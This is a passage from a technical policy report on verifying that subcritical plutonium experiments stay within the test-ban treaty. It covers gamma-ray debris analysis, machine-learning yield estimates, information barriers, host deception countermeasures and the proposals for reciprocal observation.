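Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A germanium detector sorts the rays by energy, and each isotope appears in the resulting spectrum as a set of narrow lines. Jones and von Hippel showed in 1997 how sensitive this method could be, using iodine-131 as their example. This isotope has a half-life of 8 days and emits a gamma ray of 364 keV (thousand electronvolts) in 79 percent of its decays.

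About 3.9 percent of plutonium fissions lead to iodine-131. A yield of 1 gram of TNT equivalent takes $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ fissions, so it leaves about $6.3 \times 10^{12}$ iodine-131 atoms, of which some 6 million decay every second at first. Jones and von Hippel considered a yield of 1 milligram in a test room with a floor of 50 square metres and the debris spread evenly over floor and ceiling. A day after the shot, 364 keV gamma rays from the iodine would cross each square metre at a rate of about 46 per second.

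Natural radioactivity in the surrounding rock contributes about 80 gamma rays per square metre per second in the same narrow band of energies. The iodine signal is therefore weaker than the background, but inspectors can still detect it if they count for long enough that it exceeds the random fluctuations in the background. For a signal five times as large as those fluctuations, the counting time is

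$$t = \frac{25\,B}{A\,\epsilon\,S^2} = \frac{25 \times 80}{0.003 \times 0.2 \times 46^2} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ seconds}$$

where $S$ and $B$ are the signal and background, $A$ is the detector's area in square metres and $\epsilon$ is the share of the rays that it registers. Jones and von Hippel round this to about 1,000 seconds. On either figure the measurement takes less than half an hour.

Because $S$ is squared, the measurement time rises quickly as the signal decays. After 30 days the iodine signal has fallen to about 4 gamma rays per square metre per second, and the same measurement takes nearly three days. After three months it would take far too long to be practical. Inspectors who come later need to measure isotopes that decay more slowly, such as zirconium-95 (half-life 64 days), ruthenium-106 (about a year) or caesium-137 (30 years).

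The example also leaves out the background iodine-131 from the plutonium itself. By Jones and von Hippel's own figures for spontaneous fission, a kilogram of stored weapon-grade plutonium builds up a steady stock of iodine-131 about equal to what a yield of 0.17 milligrams would create. Six kilograms would contain about as much before the shot as a milligram of yield adds. Inspectors could correct for this only if they knew roughly how much plutonium there was and how the host had stored it.

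### Comparing fission products with plutonium

To get a yield from a single line, inspectors must also know where the debris went, because material on the far wall of a vessel gives a weaker signal than material next to the detector. They can avoid this problem by dividing the strength of a fission-product line by that of a plutonium-239 line. If both substances have settled in the same places, the effect of location cancels out. Jones and von Hippel mentioned this method, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues developed it in their 2026 work on machine learning.

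For a fission product $i$, the ratio is

$$R_i = \frac{\lambda_i I_i}{\lambda_{\rm Pu} I_{\rm Pu}} \; S \; D_i(\Delta t) \left[ r_{\rm pre} + f_i\,\frac{M}{m}\,\frac{Y}{E_f} \right]$$

The first fraction contains only published nuclear data, namely each isotope's decay rate ($\lambda$) and the share of its decays that produce the chosen gamma ray ($I$). The last term in the brackets is the number of fission product atoms the test created per atom of plutonium-239. It equals the number of fissions, $Y/E_f$, times the share $f_i$ that lead to this product, divided by the number of plutonium atoms. The number of plutonium atoms is their total mass $m$ divided by the mass $M$ of one atom. The ratio therefore increases linearly with the yield.

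In a test with a kilogram of plutonium and a yield equivalent to 1 gram of TNT, only about one plutonium atom in 15 billion splits. But an atom of zirconium-95, a fission product, is about 137,000 times as likely to decay on a given day as an atom of plutonium-239, whose half-life is 24,000 years. It is also far more likely to emit a usable gamma ray when it decays.

Inspectors may not know four of the quantities in the equation:

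- **Shielding, $S$.** Steel absorbs low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones. The plutonium line used in the 2026 study is at 375 keV, and a useful line from niobium-95 is at 766 keV. With standard absorption figures for iron, the ratio between them is about three times as high behind an 8 cm wall as behind a 3 cm wall. An inspector who underestimates the thickness will overestimate the yield.
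- **Elapsed time, $\Delta t$.** Between one month and one year after a test, zirconium-95 falls by a factor of nearly 40, while ruthenium-106 falls by less than half. Comparing the two can help to date the test if the host won't.
- **Plutonium mass, $m$.** Twice as much plutonium halves the ratio for the same yield.
- **Earlier fissions, $r_{\rm pre}$.** A kilogram of plutonium that has been in storage for more than a year contains about as much zirconium-95 as a yield of 1.4 milligrams would create. Neutrons from spontaneous fission also split other nuclei, and a solid ball multiplies them more than a thin shell does, so the metal's earlier shape matters too.

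The vessel wall also provides evidence, because neutrons from the experiment turn some atoms in its steel into radioactive isotopes, known as activation products. In 2020 von Hippel proposed measuring these after subcritical experiments to determine the fission yield. They lie inside the metal, so a host could not remove them by cleaning out the debris. But the steel also absorbs neutrons from the source that starts the fissions, and a strong source could activate the wall even with no plutonium in the vessel.

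In 2021 de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated both kinds of evidence. They noted that a subcritical experiment might produce too little radioactivity to detect above the natural background and the effects of the diagnostic equipment. That could make the method easier for a host to accept, because a foreign team would find no violation and could learn little about how close the plutonium had come to criticality. The background from storage helps hide that information. Von Hippel puts the yield of the planned American experiments at about 0.07 milligrams, which would add only 5 percent to the zirconium-95 already in a kilogram of old plutonium.

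### Sixty-six million simulated spectra

Each line gives only one equation with several unknowns, so inspectors have to combine many lines. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues used machine learning to do this in their 2026 study. They simulated a plutonium assembly before, during and after a test, with its debris spread over the inside of a steel vessel and a germanium detector 20 cm from the outer wall.

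They varied the yield (1,000 values from 0.1 milligrams to 1 ton), the time since the test (11 values from 30 to 365 days), the wall thickness (six values from 3 to 8 cm), the plutonium mass (ten values from 0.15 to 3 kg), its shape before the test (ball or shell) and the counting time (five values from 1.5 to 24 hours). This gave 6.6 million combinations, and ten copies of each with different random noise made 66 million spectra.

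For each spectrum, they calculated up to 82 ratios of a fission-product line to the 375 keV plutonium line. They set a ratio to zero if its fission-product line was too faint to detect, and discarded the spectrum if the plutonium line was too faint. They then trained programs to decide whether a yield was above a chosen threshold and to estimate the yield itself.

They compared six types of program on the first task. The table gives F1 scores at three of the six thresholds they tried. An F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that were over the threshold with the share of tests over the threshold that the program flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

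| Program | 1 g threshold | 1 kg threshold | 100 kg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Random forest (many independent decision trees) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Single decision tree | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Neural network | 0.903 | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.892 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.882 | 0.975 | 0.908 |

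These scores overstate how well all six programs perform, because most of the simulated yields were far from the threshold and so were easy to classify. The researchers therefore retested XGBoost, which had scored highest, on yields from one-tenth to ten times each threshold. Its scores stayed above 0.96 for thresholds from 1 gram to 100 kg. The Soviet definition of a hydronuclear test allowed yields up to 100 kg, far more than the American one.

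Nearly all the errors occurred at yields close to the limit. With a limit of 1 kg, the program classified more than 95 percent of tests correctly even for yields within 100 grams of it. With a limit of 10 kg, it passed 2 percent of tests that had yielded 13 kg and wrongly flagged 13 percent of those that had yielded 9 kg. The second error rate is higher partly because 9 kg is much closer to the limit. A 13 percent false-alarm rate is far too high for a government deciding whether to accuse a rival, but it applies only to a host that tests just below the limit. An experiment yielding a fraction of a milligram would not be mistaken for one of 10 kg.

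On the second task, the estimated yield was wrong by 12.4 percent on average. Four-fifths of the estimates were between 16.5 percent too low and 19.7 percent too high. The best results were for yields from about 100 grams to 1 kg, because some fission-product lines are too faint at smaller yields, and radiation from fission products obscures the plutonium line at larger ones.

This is also why the best time to measure depends on the threshold. To judge whether a test exceeded 1 gram, inspectors should measure early, before the fission products decay. For thresholds well above 100 grams, they do better after a year, when the plutonium line has emerged. Longer counting helps with small yields but makes no difference around 100 kg, where 1.5 hours is already enough.

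The program classified tests practically as well with 45 lines as with all 82 ratios, and it needed only eight lines for thresholds up to 100 grams. Niobium-95 and ruthenium-106 were especially informative at low yields. So was a line at 511 keV, which comes from positrons annihilating with electrons and reflects the total amount of fission products more than the amount of any single one.

### How the program copes with an unknown mass

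These results are better than one would expect from the equation, because the program reached its 12.4 percent error without being given the plutonium mass. The yield appears in the equation only as $Y/m$, so a 1 kg yield from 3 kg of plutonium and a 50-gram yield from 0.15 kg produce the same number of fission-product atoms per plutonium atom. If inspectors knew only that the mass was between 0.15 and 3 kg, a ratio alone would leave the yield uncertain by a factor of 20.

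Some information about the mass must reach the program in another way. It may come from which lines are too faint to detect, since that depends on the absolute strength of the radiation. Less reassuringly, the program may have learned the peculiarities of the simulated data. Every simulated test, in both training and evaluation, used one of the same ten masses. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues found that for the higher thresholds the program had partly learned separate rules for different masses instead of a general rule about yield. A real experiment could use any mass, including one between two of the ten. Testing the program on masses absent from its training data would take little effort and should be done before anyone relies on the 12.4 percent figure.

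The program also did badly on conditions outside its training range. A host could exploit this by using more than 3 kg of plutonium or a vessel wall thicker than 8 cm. The researchers sensibly recommend training on wide ranges, but someone still has to choose the limits of those ranges.

Inspectors could also ask the host for the missing values. Knowing the date of the test improved results at low yields, and knowing the plutonium mass improved them at high yields. Knowing the wall thickness made no clear difference. But a wrong value makes the estimate worse than no value would, so a host could mislead inspectors by declaring a false mass. Inspectors would need an independent way to check the declared mass.

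### What a field trial would need

All of these results come from simulations. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues do not expect data from real experiments to become readily available. They have published their code and 13.2 million of the simulated spectra, so a suspicious government could train its own program and compare the answers. That would reveal a programming mistake, but not a false assumption about the physics if both sides shared it.

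One such assumption is that the fission products and the plutonium settle in the same places. *Nuclear forensics using gamma-ray spectroscopy* (2016) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares caesium-137 with plutonium-239 in glass that formed in the desert during Trinity, the first nuclear test, and uses the ratio to estimate the yield. The estimates were well below the true yield of 21 kilotons, partly because caesium evaporates easily and separated from the plutonium in the fireball, and partly because the calculation ignored fissions in the bomb's uranium.

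Caesium cannot drift away from a sealed vessel as it did from the Trinity fireball, but it might condense on a different part of the wall from the plutonium. The 2026 study found that changing the distribution of the debris as a whole had little effect, but that does not show what happens if the elements separate. Zirconium and niobium are probably safer choices because neither evaporates easily. Vessels can also leak, as one did in Nevada in 2019, but escaping debris would distort the ratio only if its composition differed from that of the debris left behind.

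To test the method properly, experimenters need a vessel containing real debris and a known number of fissions. A subcritical experiment normally produces too few fissions, and a supercritical one is banned. Experimenters could instead irradiate a small piece of plutonium in a reactor until it has undergone, for example, $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ fissions, the number in a 1 kg test, and then blow it up in a subcritical experiment. The explosives would scatter the plutonium and its fission products much as in a real test, while the experiment stayed far below critical. The vessel wall would lack the activation products of a real 1 kg test, so this would check only the debris method.

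The inspectors in such a trial should not know the number of fissions, the plutonium mass or the wall thickness. Some of the vessels should come from hosts who are trying to deceive the inspectors, because an honest host would never use the tricks that inspectors most need to detect.

No government appears to have announced a trial of vessel measurements, but there are precedents for the practical side. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes an exercise that UNIDIR held in March 2023 at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. Inspectors, accompanied by a host team, used radiation measurements to confirm that selected objects were not nuclear. That is easier than determining how much fission took place inside a sealed vessel, but a trial in Nevada could use the same division into hosts and inspectors. The NNSA also has recent experience with radioactive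 materials in field experiments. Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*, reports that its P-Tunnel explosion of 30 September used radioactive tracers as well as chemical explosives.

Access would have to change too, because crews at PULSE seal the vessel into a tunnel after the shot. The simulations assume that a detector is placed 20 cm from the vessel for up to 24 hours, at least a month after the shot. The host would therefore have to delay sealing the tunnel or leave a way in. Inspectors would also have to confirm that they were measuring the right vessel. *New confidence-building measures can reduce tensions around subcritical tests*, by de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites research on recognising a piece of steel by its natural "fingerprint" and on tags made of reflective particles.

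### The same debris from a legal and an illegal test

Even a perfect measurement of the debris would give only the total number of fissions. It would not show whether the chain reaction grew at any moment, which is the legal question.

Suppose two experiments each yield 1 gram, or $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ fissions. In the first, the plutonium stays at $k = 0.95$ and a very strong neutron source starts 8 trillion fissions, each of which leads to a chain of about 20. In the second, a much weaker source starts 730 million fissions, and the plutonium then spends a microsecond at $k = 1.1$. Only the first is legal under the zero-yield standard. With the same plutonium and vessel, the fission products would be practically identical, but the timing of the prompt gamma rays would distinguish the two experiments.

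This seems at first to conflict with an earlier paper by the same group, *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper reported that a program trained and tested on thousands of simulated cases could separate subcritical from supercritical tests with 97 percent accuracy, using spectra taken a month afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the supercritical tests in that set mostly had larger yields, so the program could use yield as a substitute for criticality. That works for typical tests but would fail if a cheat chose an unusual one. The group was more careful in the 2026 study, estimating only the yield and stating that the sign of $\alpha$ has no signature of its own in the spectrum.

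As with the total prompt radiation, inspectors can still use the yield to settle the legal question if they also know enough about the neutron source. In this example, they would have to establish that the source could not have started anywhere near 8 trillion fissions. Without that information, the yield is enough only if it is too large for any subcritical experiment to have produced.

### How large a legal yield can be

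The 1997 estimate of that limit was 0.1 micrograms, and the 2026 estimate was a few tens of grams, more than a hundred million times larger. Both can be right because they assume different experiments.

The neutron source accounts for nearly all the difference. The first row below is the 1997 limit, and the last is a rough reconstruction of how a subcritical experiment could reach tens of grams. The reconstruction assumes that a source as strong as the pulsed reactor in the 1997 paper could somehow deliver all its neutrons directly into the plutonium, instead of the 0.23 percent that arrive from half a metre away.

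| Experiment | Source neutrons | $k$ | Fissions | Fission yield (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 limit, commercial source at 50 cm | $10^8$ | 1 | $1.5 \times 10^7$ | 0.09 micrograms |
| Planned US experiments, as von Hippel described them in 2020 | not stated | 0.95 at peak | $10^{10}$ | 0.07 milligrams |
| 1997 model, pulsed reactor at 50 cm | $10^{14}$ | 1 | $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 90 milligrams |
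| 1997 model, deuterium-tritium gas inside the plutonium | $10^{13}$ | 0.8 | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 156 milligrams |
| 1997 model, all the reactor's neutrons entering the plutonium | $10^{14}$ | 1 | $6.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 40 grams |

Compression matters much less, changing the limit by a factor of about two rather than a hundred million. Jones and von Hippel used plutonium at its ordinary density and chose a ball large enough to reach $k = 1$, whereas the later simulations model a compressed assembly. Doubling the density brings the nuclei closer together, so each neutron generation takes about half as long and twice as many generations fit into a microsecond. At $k = 1$, that doubles the number of fissions per source neutron. But a just-critical ball at twice the density also has half the radius, so it catches only a quarter as many neutrons from a distant source, and the overall yield halves.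 With a source inside the plutonium, there is no such loss of neutrons, so the yield doubles.

No real implosion would hold the plutonium at the threshold for a full microsecond, so a practical experiment would stay well below 40 grams, even with such a source.

An inspector who applied either number to every experiment would make serious mistakes. The planned American experiments would exceed the 1997 limit by a factor of nearly 800 while remaining subcritical, because their designers do not rely on a commercial neutron source half a metre away. Von Hippel mentions that a beam of high-energy X-rays could also start fissions inside the plutonium. An inspector who required tens of grams before alleging a violation would have no grounds to challenge a supercritical test of 1 gram. The 2026 study suggests that a yield threshold would be easier to verify than the present standard, partly for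 this reason.

Debris could also implicate a host that had followed the American rules. Von Hippel does not believe that the treaty's negotiators discussed subcritical experiments with neutron sources. He quotes Russia's chief negotiator, Grigory Berdennikov, as saying in 2005 that permitted explosive experiments must be "purely chemical". By that standard, fresh fission products in the vessel would be evidence of a violation, even if everyone agreed that the plutonium had never gone supercritical.

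## What a reciprocal observation arrangement would contain

Inspectors can use prompt radiation or debris to judge an experiment only if the host lets them bring a detector underground. No two governments have agreed on a procedure for this, but officials and researchers have proposed parts of one. The proposals differ mainly in how much access each side would have to give.

### The proposals

The most far-reaching offer came from Hruby (2023), the head of the American programme, in *The CTBT*, a speech to a CTBTO conference that June. Hruby said the United States was open to "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment at each other's subcritical experiments" and hoped to work with Russia and China. Hruby also offered to host foreign observers for research on monitoring methods, and said the NNSA was considering live video of its experiments. In the long term, observers might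 watch from a control room and help maintain the chain of custody for the detectors' containers, meaning the seals, records and continuous watch that show nobody has altered or swapped them.

The detectors are the valuable part of this offer because a video of a closed steel vessel would show nothing about neutrons. Hruby mentioned "many technical ideas" but did not say what the detectors would measure, how many experiments they would cover or who would judge the result.

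Lewis's 2018 plan is narrower and would confine American and Russian subcritical experiments to one laboratory each and open both laboratories to checks. It would supplement the CTBT, because the treaty cannot impose unusually close monitoring on only two members. Lewis also saw an advantage in keeping the deal bilateral, since neither country would then have to give technical details of its experiments to the treaty's other members. The drawback is that those members would have to rely on the two governments' account of the result. China would also be outside the deal. Britain, which conducts its experiments in Nevada with the Americans, would be covered if the rules applied to the laboratory and not just to its owner.

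Under von Hippel's 2020 proposal, visitors would measure the containment vessel after a shot. The host would not have to admit foreigners during the experiment, but the visitors would learn only the fission yield. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer argued that transparency measures could calm suspicions about very small tests before mutual accusations led to a return to full-scale testing. Both had joined the tour of Nevada the previous November, and their technical work covers both prompt radiation and debris.

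The most modest plan is based on Article IV.C of the treaty, under which states should first try to "clarify and resolve" concerns about compliance among themselves. Once the treaty is in force, a state that receives a formal request for clarification must answer within 48 hours. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, written for the research group Open Nuclear Network, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) argue that the nuclear-armed signatories could follow the spirit of the clause now. They could voluntarily declare features of their test sites and invite others to confirm them by looking around, interviewing staff and reading selected records, such as the rules for preventing a chain reaction.

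Chalmers and Wingo distinguish a visit, where a host tries to reassure its guests, from an inspection, where the guests look for violations. A visit is much easier to arrange. The treaty's rules for inspections run to 110 paragraphs, and a draft manual for them had reached 171 pages by 2006. In 2003 Russia flew the head of the CTBTO over Novaya Zemlya by helicopter, measured the general level of gamma radiation and explained the subcritical experiments there. Chalmers and Wingo think the hosts may have used simple detectors of their own, in which case the guest gained little beyond the explanation.

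| Proposal | What each side gives | What each side gets |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory each (2018) | The right to conduct such experiments anywhere else | Checks at the rival's laboratory, and a clear breach if the rival uses another site |
| Vessel measurements (2020) | Access to the vessel after the shot | An estimate of the fission yield |
| Reciprocal observation (2023) | Access for the rival's detectors and observers during the shot | Radiation data from the experiment |
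| Declarations and visits (2024) | Site descriptions, tours and selected records | Help in interpreting satellite images |

Under equal access, Russia and China would reveal more new information than the United States, which already publishes photographs and descriptions of its equipment. Von Hippel also points out that the United States is spending more than a billion dollars to learn what Russia or China could learn much more cheaply from hydronuclear tests. If either country has been conducting such tests, it would lose that cheaper method, while the United States would keep its own.

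Visits can also worsen suspicions. Chalmers and Wingo recount how Russia invited American and British teams to former Soviet biological weapons facilities in the 1990s, then arbitrarily refused access and gave contradictory explanations. Russian teams visited American sites in return, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and Russian media later claimed that Pfizer was producing biological weapons. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that visits work best when they are discreet and happen before anyone makes a public accusation. They accept that an informal visit to Novaya Zemlya may not be enough to settle American concerns about past experiments there.

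### One experiment, step by step

Under a reciprocal arrangement, a Russian team could observe a subcritical experiment in Nevada, and an American team could do the same at Novaya Zemlya. Nobody has published a full procedure, but one can be assembled from Hruby's offer and the list of possible deceptions that Jones and von Hippel drew up in 1997.

The host first declares the date, the chamber, the thickness of the vessel wall, the neutron source's maximum output and an approximate plutonium mass. Any of these declarations could be false. The visitors can check the wall thickness with an ultrasonic gauge, and the source's output by asking the host to fire it at their detector with no plutonium present. The plutonium mass is harder to check without revealing the design.

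The host could also declare only its innocent experiments for observation. To prevent this, it would have to list every experiment for the year and let the visitors choose. If one of three experiments is illegal and the visitors observe one at random, they have a one-in-three chance of picking it. If the host repeats this every year, the chance that they pick an illegal one at least once in three years is

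$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

At five experiments a year, Lewis's estimate for Russia, the chance falls to 49 percent. The visitors should choose only after the host has loaded the vessel, because otherwise the host could replace the plutonium assembly with a harmless one.

Next, both sides inspect the instruments. The host worries about hidden sensors, which the 1988 rule of two identical sets addresses. The visitors worry that the host will tamper with the detector once it is out of their sight, so they need seals that the host cannot copy. One type is a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective particles. Lit from several angles, the particles produce a pattern that is very hard to reproduce, so the visitors can compare photographs taken before and after. They must also check the container itself, because a host could leave the seal alone and cut through the back.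 The visitors also keep a small radioactive source with them and use it to check whether the detector is still as sensitive as when it arrived.

The visitors then seal the equipment in place and leave. This is a weak point, because safety rules may require the host's crew to be the last people in the chamber. Jones and von Hippel suggest countermeasures for the most obvious tricks:

| What the host might do | Countermeasure |
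|---|---|
| Cut the detector's power | A battery-powered device that records any interruption |
| Cut the signal cable or substitute another signal | A regular test pulse that sets off an alarm if it stops |
| Move the detector | A rigid pipe around the detector and cable |
| Fire the experiment somewhere else in the tunnels | Seismic sensors in the corridor that locate the explosion |
| Let the explosion destroy the detector | A steel pipe, or a foil that the visitors recover afterwards |

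The host could only partly mask a test by moving the detector farther away. Radiation falls with the square of the distance, so moving a detector from 2 metres to 20 weakens the signal a hundredfold. To make the largest hydronuclear test look subcritical by distance alone, the host would have to weaken the signal by about ten orders of magnitude, which would mean moving the detector some 200 km.

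Moving the experiment is a greater risk for the visitors, because their detector might be pointed at a decoy. They could check the location by comparing when the shock reached each seismic sensor. If the shock travels through the rock at 2 km per second, a one-metre difference in distance to a sensor changes the arrival time by half a millisecond, which is easy to measure. However, a vessel that contains the explosion well would also weaken the signal at the sensors.

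A host with fast electronics could defeat the test pulse that Jones and von Hippel suggest sending about every tenth of a second. The part of the experiment that matters lasts about a microsecond, and there are 100,000 microseconds between pulses. The host could therefore disconnect the cable, feed in a recording of an innocent experiment and reconnect the cable before the next pulse. A better design would record the signal inside the sealed detector and digitally sign the data there, so that observers could detect any substitution on the cable.

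Equipment also fails by accident, and a host could cause a failure deliberately and call it an accident. To leave the host little to gain from this, the agreement should treat a missing reading as a missed observation, whatever the cause, and entitle the visitors to observe another experiment.

After the shot, the teams open the detector together and read the result. A dishonest host might have altered the software to report every experiment as legal. The teams can test for this by feeding the instrument artificial signals, some rising and some falling, before and after the experiment. Both sides should also keep copies of the program, so that neither can replace it later.

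The last step is a joint statement, which the visitors could also obstruct, for example by refusing to sign for political reasons. The teams can agree on the wording in advance and leave only the result blank. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) contains a useful model, which states with 95 percent confidence that there was "no more than Y tons of fission yield" in the explosion at a given place and time. This wording reports only what the instrument measured in that one experiment and leaves governments to decide whether the experiment was legal.

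### Keeping the visitors from learning too much

Neutrino detection would be the ideal way to protect secrets, but it would require a detector larger than any suitable one now under construction. Fission products emit neutrinos as they decay, and these particles pass through rock almost unhindered, so the visitors could keep their detector in a separate cavern and never go near the experiment. Neither side could do much to interfere with the other. The detector would have to be very large because almost all the neutrinos would pass through it undetected. Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues calculate that even at the closest possible distance, it would need an active mass of about 500,000 tons to rule out a fission yield of 1 kg. Hyper-Kamiokande in Japan, the largest suitable detector now under construction, will have less than 200,000 tons.

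The method suits larger explosions better. A detector weighing about 10 tons, placed 20 metres away, could show that a 10-ton blast was not entirely nuclear. Such a detector might have helped with the Nevada explosion of October 2023, but the method is no use for subcritical experiments.

The visitors' detector therefore has to be near the plutonium, where it can pick up much more than they need to answer the legal question. Besides the curve of $\alpha$, they could obtain a full spectrum of the debris, which reveals the isotopes in the plutonium. An analyst can use those to estimate the plutonium's age.

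The usual remedy is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the sensitive measurement but displays only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Researchers have developed the idea mostly for checking warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a recent version that sends neutrons through an object, counts those whose travel times fall within two windows, and discards the rest of the spectrum. Plates of highly enriched uranium stood in for a genuine warhead component, and plates of depleted uranium for a fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates gave a different result. A digitiser, which records the signal in more detail, was used only to calibrate and validate the system.

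Two counting windows would suit a subcritical experiment well. After the neutron burst, one counter would collect gamma rays for a short interval, and a second would do so for an equal interval 100 nanoseconds later. If the second count were lower by an agreed margin, the light would turn green. The device must not display the counts, because the visitors could calculate $\alpha$ from their ratio.

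The number of gamma rays needed depends on how close the plutonium is to critical. If $n$ is the first count and $q = e^{\alpha \Delta t}$ is the factor by which the signal changes, the expected difference is $n(1-q)$ and its random fluctuation is about $\sqrt{n(1+q)}$. For a difference five times as large as the fluctuation,

$$n = \frac{25\,(1+q)}{(1-q)^2}$$

With a generation time of 10 nanoseconds and a constant $\alpha$, an experiment needs a first count of about 260 at $k = 0.95$ and about 5,300 at $k = 0.99$.

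This leaks information even if the device displays only yes or no. If the device collects only a few hundred gamma rays and cannot give a clear answer, the visitors can infer that the plutonium was probably very close to critical. The host can avoid this with a stronger neutron burst, but must choose the strength before knowing exactly how the experiment will go.

A similar problem arises with the debris. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues point out that classifying a yield as above or below a threshold reveals less than estimating it, which matters if the host regards the yield as secret. But visitors who could change the threshold and ask again could still estimate the yield. If it lay between 1 gram and 100 kg, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow it down to a factor of about 2. The agreement should therefore allow only one question per vessel, with the threshold fixed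 beforehand.

The barrier also makes mistakes harder to resolve. If the red light comes on after a legal experiment, the host cannot repeat the shot and can prove it complied only by revealing the data the barrier was meant to protect. Inspectors can still check the result weeks later by measuring the debris in the vessel with a different instrument. The two sides might also store the full record in a safe that neither can open alone. A host might accept that more readily than immediate disclosure, though it would still be giving a rival partial control over a secret.

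### Criticality or a yield threshold

All of this assumes that the two sides have agreed on what to measure. Checking the zero-yield standard requires a detector during the shot, whereas inspectors could check a yield limit afterwards from the debris alone. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues argue that such a limit might also calm tensions more, since inspectors could reach a conclusion that both sides trusted.

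Negotiators considered yield limits before they settled on zero. The United States proposed 1.8 kg of TNT equivalent and Britain 45 kg. Both are far above the yield of any likely subcritical experiment, so an instrument could easily tell a legal American experiment from a violation. But even the lower limit would make typical hydronuclear tests legal. According to von Hippel, these tests typically yield less than a kilogram, and American accusations against Russia probably concern tests of this kind.

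The British figure would allow much more. Jones and von Hippel's model experiment uses 25 kg of chemical explosive, so a fission yield of 45 kg would release nearly twice as much energy as the explosive.

A supercritical test can also overshoot either limit by accident. At $k = 1.1$ the rate of fission grows by a factor of $e$ every tenth of a microsecond, so the yield can rise from 1.8 to 45 kg, a factor of 25, in only about a third of a microsecond. According to a declassified American intelligence document cited by Chalmers and Wingo, a Chinese hydronuclear experiment went out of control in 1993. A country that aimed just below a yield limit would run the same risk.

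De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest a much lower limit of around 1 gram. They are fairly confident that tests within this limit would be useless for designing new warheads in countries with little weapons experience, but unsure how much it would restrain established nuclear powers. A limit in the milligram range might restrain those powers more but would be harder to verify.

The case for a permitted yield is strong on verification and weaker on politics. Any limit above zero would reopen an agreement that the nuclear powers did not accept until 1996, and many other signatories would see it as permission for small nuclear tests. The two governments could avoid this by keeping zero yield as the legal standard and using a threshold only to trigger questions. For example, if measurements at a vessel showed a yield above 1 gram, the host would have to let inspectors examine the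 neutron source. The planned American experiments, at about 0.07 milligrams, would be some 14,000 times below that threshold. A supercritical test of half a gram would not trigger questions, but accepting that gap is a smaller concession than making such a test legal.

### Experiments at undeclared sites

A host could let visitors confirm that every experiment in its declared laboratory was subcritical and conduct a banned test somewhere else. The Chinese accident of 1993 reportedly happened at a research institute, the Southwest Institute of Fluid Physics, and not at the Lop Nur test site. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports that the Soviet Union conducted some weapons-related explosive experiments inside large steel vessels called Kolba, and that putting a vessel inside a large cavity could muffle the seismic signal further.

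Lewis's rule would help a little. If the two countries had promised to use only one laboratory each, a plutonium experiment anywhere else would be a breach whatever its yield, so an accuser would have to show only that the experiment took place, not that it went supercritical. Even that is difficult from a distance. In their 2021 work on onsite verification, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues say the only off-site evidence that might distinguish a banned test in the kilogram range from a subcritical experiment is satellite images of suspiciously large vessels going into tunnels. A host could hide the vessel by bringing it in under a roof or assembling it inside.

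The dispute over Lop Nur shows that such thin evidence can leave even a much larger alleged test unresolved. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the American accusation that China prepared tests of hundreds of tons and used decoupling to hide them, including one on 22 June 2020. An issue brief from the arms control group Deep Cuts quotes Robert Floyd of the CTBTO as saying that the network's data alone could not establish the cause of that day's two seismic events with confidence. Detectors at a declared Chinese laboratory would have settled the matter only if the alleged test had taken place there.

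Nuclear safeguards once had a similar gap. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only the facilities that governments had declared, until it emerged after 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, gave inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues see this as evidence that governments can close such gaps once they recognise them.

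The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because safeguards inspectors can also check a country's accounts of its nuclear material for discrepancies. No foreign inspector tracks the plutonium inside the American, Russian or Chinese weapons programmes, so a laboratory there could use a kilogram of it without leaving a gap in any record that outsiders can see.

Inspections under the CTBT would not solve the problem even if the treaty entered into force. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection. Chalmers and Wingo write that inspectors would very probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tons, but that yield is more than 50,000 times the American limit for a hydronuclear test. The host could also restrict access to up to 50 square kilometres of the inspected area. A single large instrument could not monitor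 a whole test site either. To cover the Nevada site, which is about 100 km across, a neutrino detector would need a mass of more than a million tons, and even then it could rule out only explosions of around 10 tons.

An intelligence agency might still learn of a secret experiment from an informant or an intercepted message. But its government may not want to publish the evidence for fear of exposing the source, and other countries may not believe an accusation they cannot check.

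## Why the offers stalled

Russia offered the United States extra measures at nuclear test sites in 2001, and the United States offered Russia and China reciprocal observation in 2023. Both offers came in conference speeches, and neither led to negotiations. Between the two offers, American officials accused Russia of breaking the zero-yield standard. They have since accused China as well, and President Trump has ordered a return to testing.

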